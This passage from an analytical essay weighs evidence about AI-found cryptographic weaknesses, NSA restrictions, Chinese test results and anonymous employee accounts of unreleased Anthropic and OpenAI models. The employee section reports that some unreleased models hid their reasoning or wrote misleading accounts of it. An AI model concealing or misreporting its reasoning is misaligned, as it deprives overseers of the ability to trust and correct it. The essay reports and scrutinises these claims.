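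If the request happened, it is better evidence of what the NSA believes than its public warning is. The agency made the request in private, so it can't have been trying to impress the public, and it had little reason to stop work that was making no progress. But outsiders know of the request only from unnamed people. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carry the same Reuters story as Faisal, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence. Reuters relied on two sources for the restrictions the agency was considering.

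The NSA was considering restrictions that would make future claims harder to check: security clearances for people who do sensitive code-breaking work with AI, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for itself at any significant findings. By contrast, the Cryptography Incident Review Group had asked laboratories to share the attacks they had tried, which systems had held up, and how much computing power they had spent on each. This would give the public evidence that an algorithm is strong, which would be hard to get from an agency that releases only warnings.

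### Chinese reactions

The article in 科技日报 came out on the morning of 2 December in China, before the NSA's warning, so it shows how a state newspaper judged the rumours and the lattice papers, but not how it judged the secret findings. It reported that the papers partly confirmed what Aaronson had written, and that Anthropic hadn't addressed the rumours of more urgent threats. It didn't treat the story as an American bluff. It also picked up indirect evidence. For example, the organisers of a closed meeting at MIT on 17 November had reportedly renamed a session on Anthropic's results "discussion" in the online programme.

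The newspaper asked whether the companies would have published promptly if Aaronson and others hadn't talked, and how to stop AI from becoming a secret weapon that some countries use to break others' codes. Aaronson didn't understand the delay either, since the lattice attack posed no imminent threat.

Chinese researchers have also published results that others can check. In September, China released 119 proposals for new encryption standards and invited the world to attack them. Researchers at universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings from the first two months and credited Chinese AI models with helping to discover 63. They rated 25 of those 63 critical. A model from Z.ai contributed to 56 of the 63. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) also reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory used its own model to find weaknesses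 in three proposals and told their designers.

These findings are much easier to verify than the American ones, because the proposals are public and nobody depends on them yet. They are also less impressive, because many proposals in such a contest have flaws their designers missed, whereas a widely used algorithm has usually survived years of attacks. The Chinese results suggest that American secrecy may not keep weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI found hidden for long, though they don't show that China could find the same ones.

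### Employees' accounts of unreleased models

A week before the lattice papers, Axios published a much broader claim about secret capabilities. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen unnamed sources described internal models far more powerful than anything the two companies had released. Many employees reportedly doubted that these models could ever be safe to release. The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it.

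Mills published no test records with these accounts, so readers don't know the model versions, tasks, scores or number of attempts. Even an expert who believed every source couldn't say what the models can do that released ones can't. The Riemann proof, which came from an unreleased version of Claude, is better evidence of a gap between unreleased and released models, but readers can learn little from it about whether anyone can control the unreleased ones.

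Two dozen sources are much stronger evidence if they reached their views separately. Suppose each was twice as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. Then 24 independent sources would multiply the odds by 2^24, or nearly 17 million, which would raise a 0.3 probability that the claim is true to near certainty. But colleagues attend the same meetings and hear about the same alarming tests. If all 24 were repeating one internal result, their accounts would together count as little more than one, and the probability would rise only to about 0.46. Employees who disagreed may also have been less likely to talk to a reporter.

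The sources' motives are mixed. An employee who says the company's models are extraordinarily powerful could raise the value of their own shares, but could lower it by saying the models are too dangerous to sell. Anonymity lets sources speak without losing their jobs, but it also lets them exaggerate without damaging their reputations. Aaronson, by contrast, wrote under his own name and faced calls for his dismissal.

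In the comments Mills quotes, neither company denied the account. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. These replies are consistent with the employees' fears, but a company with only moderately better models could have given them too.

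The government may already have better evidence. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He didn't identify the models, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the ones that alarmed the employees.
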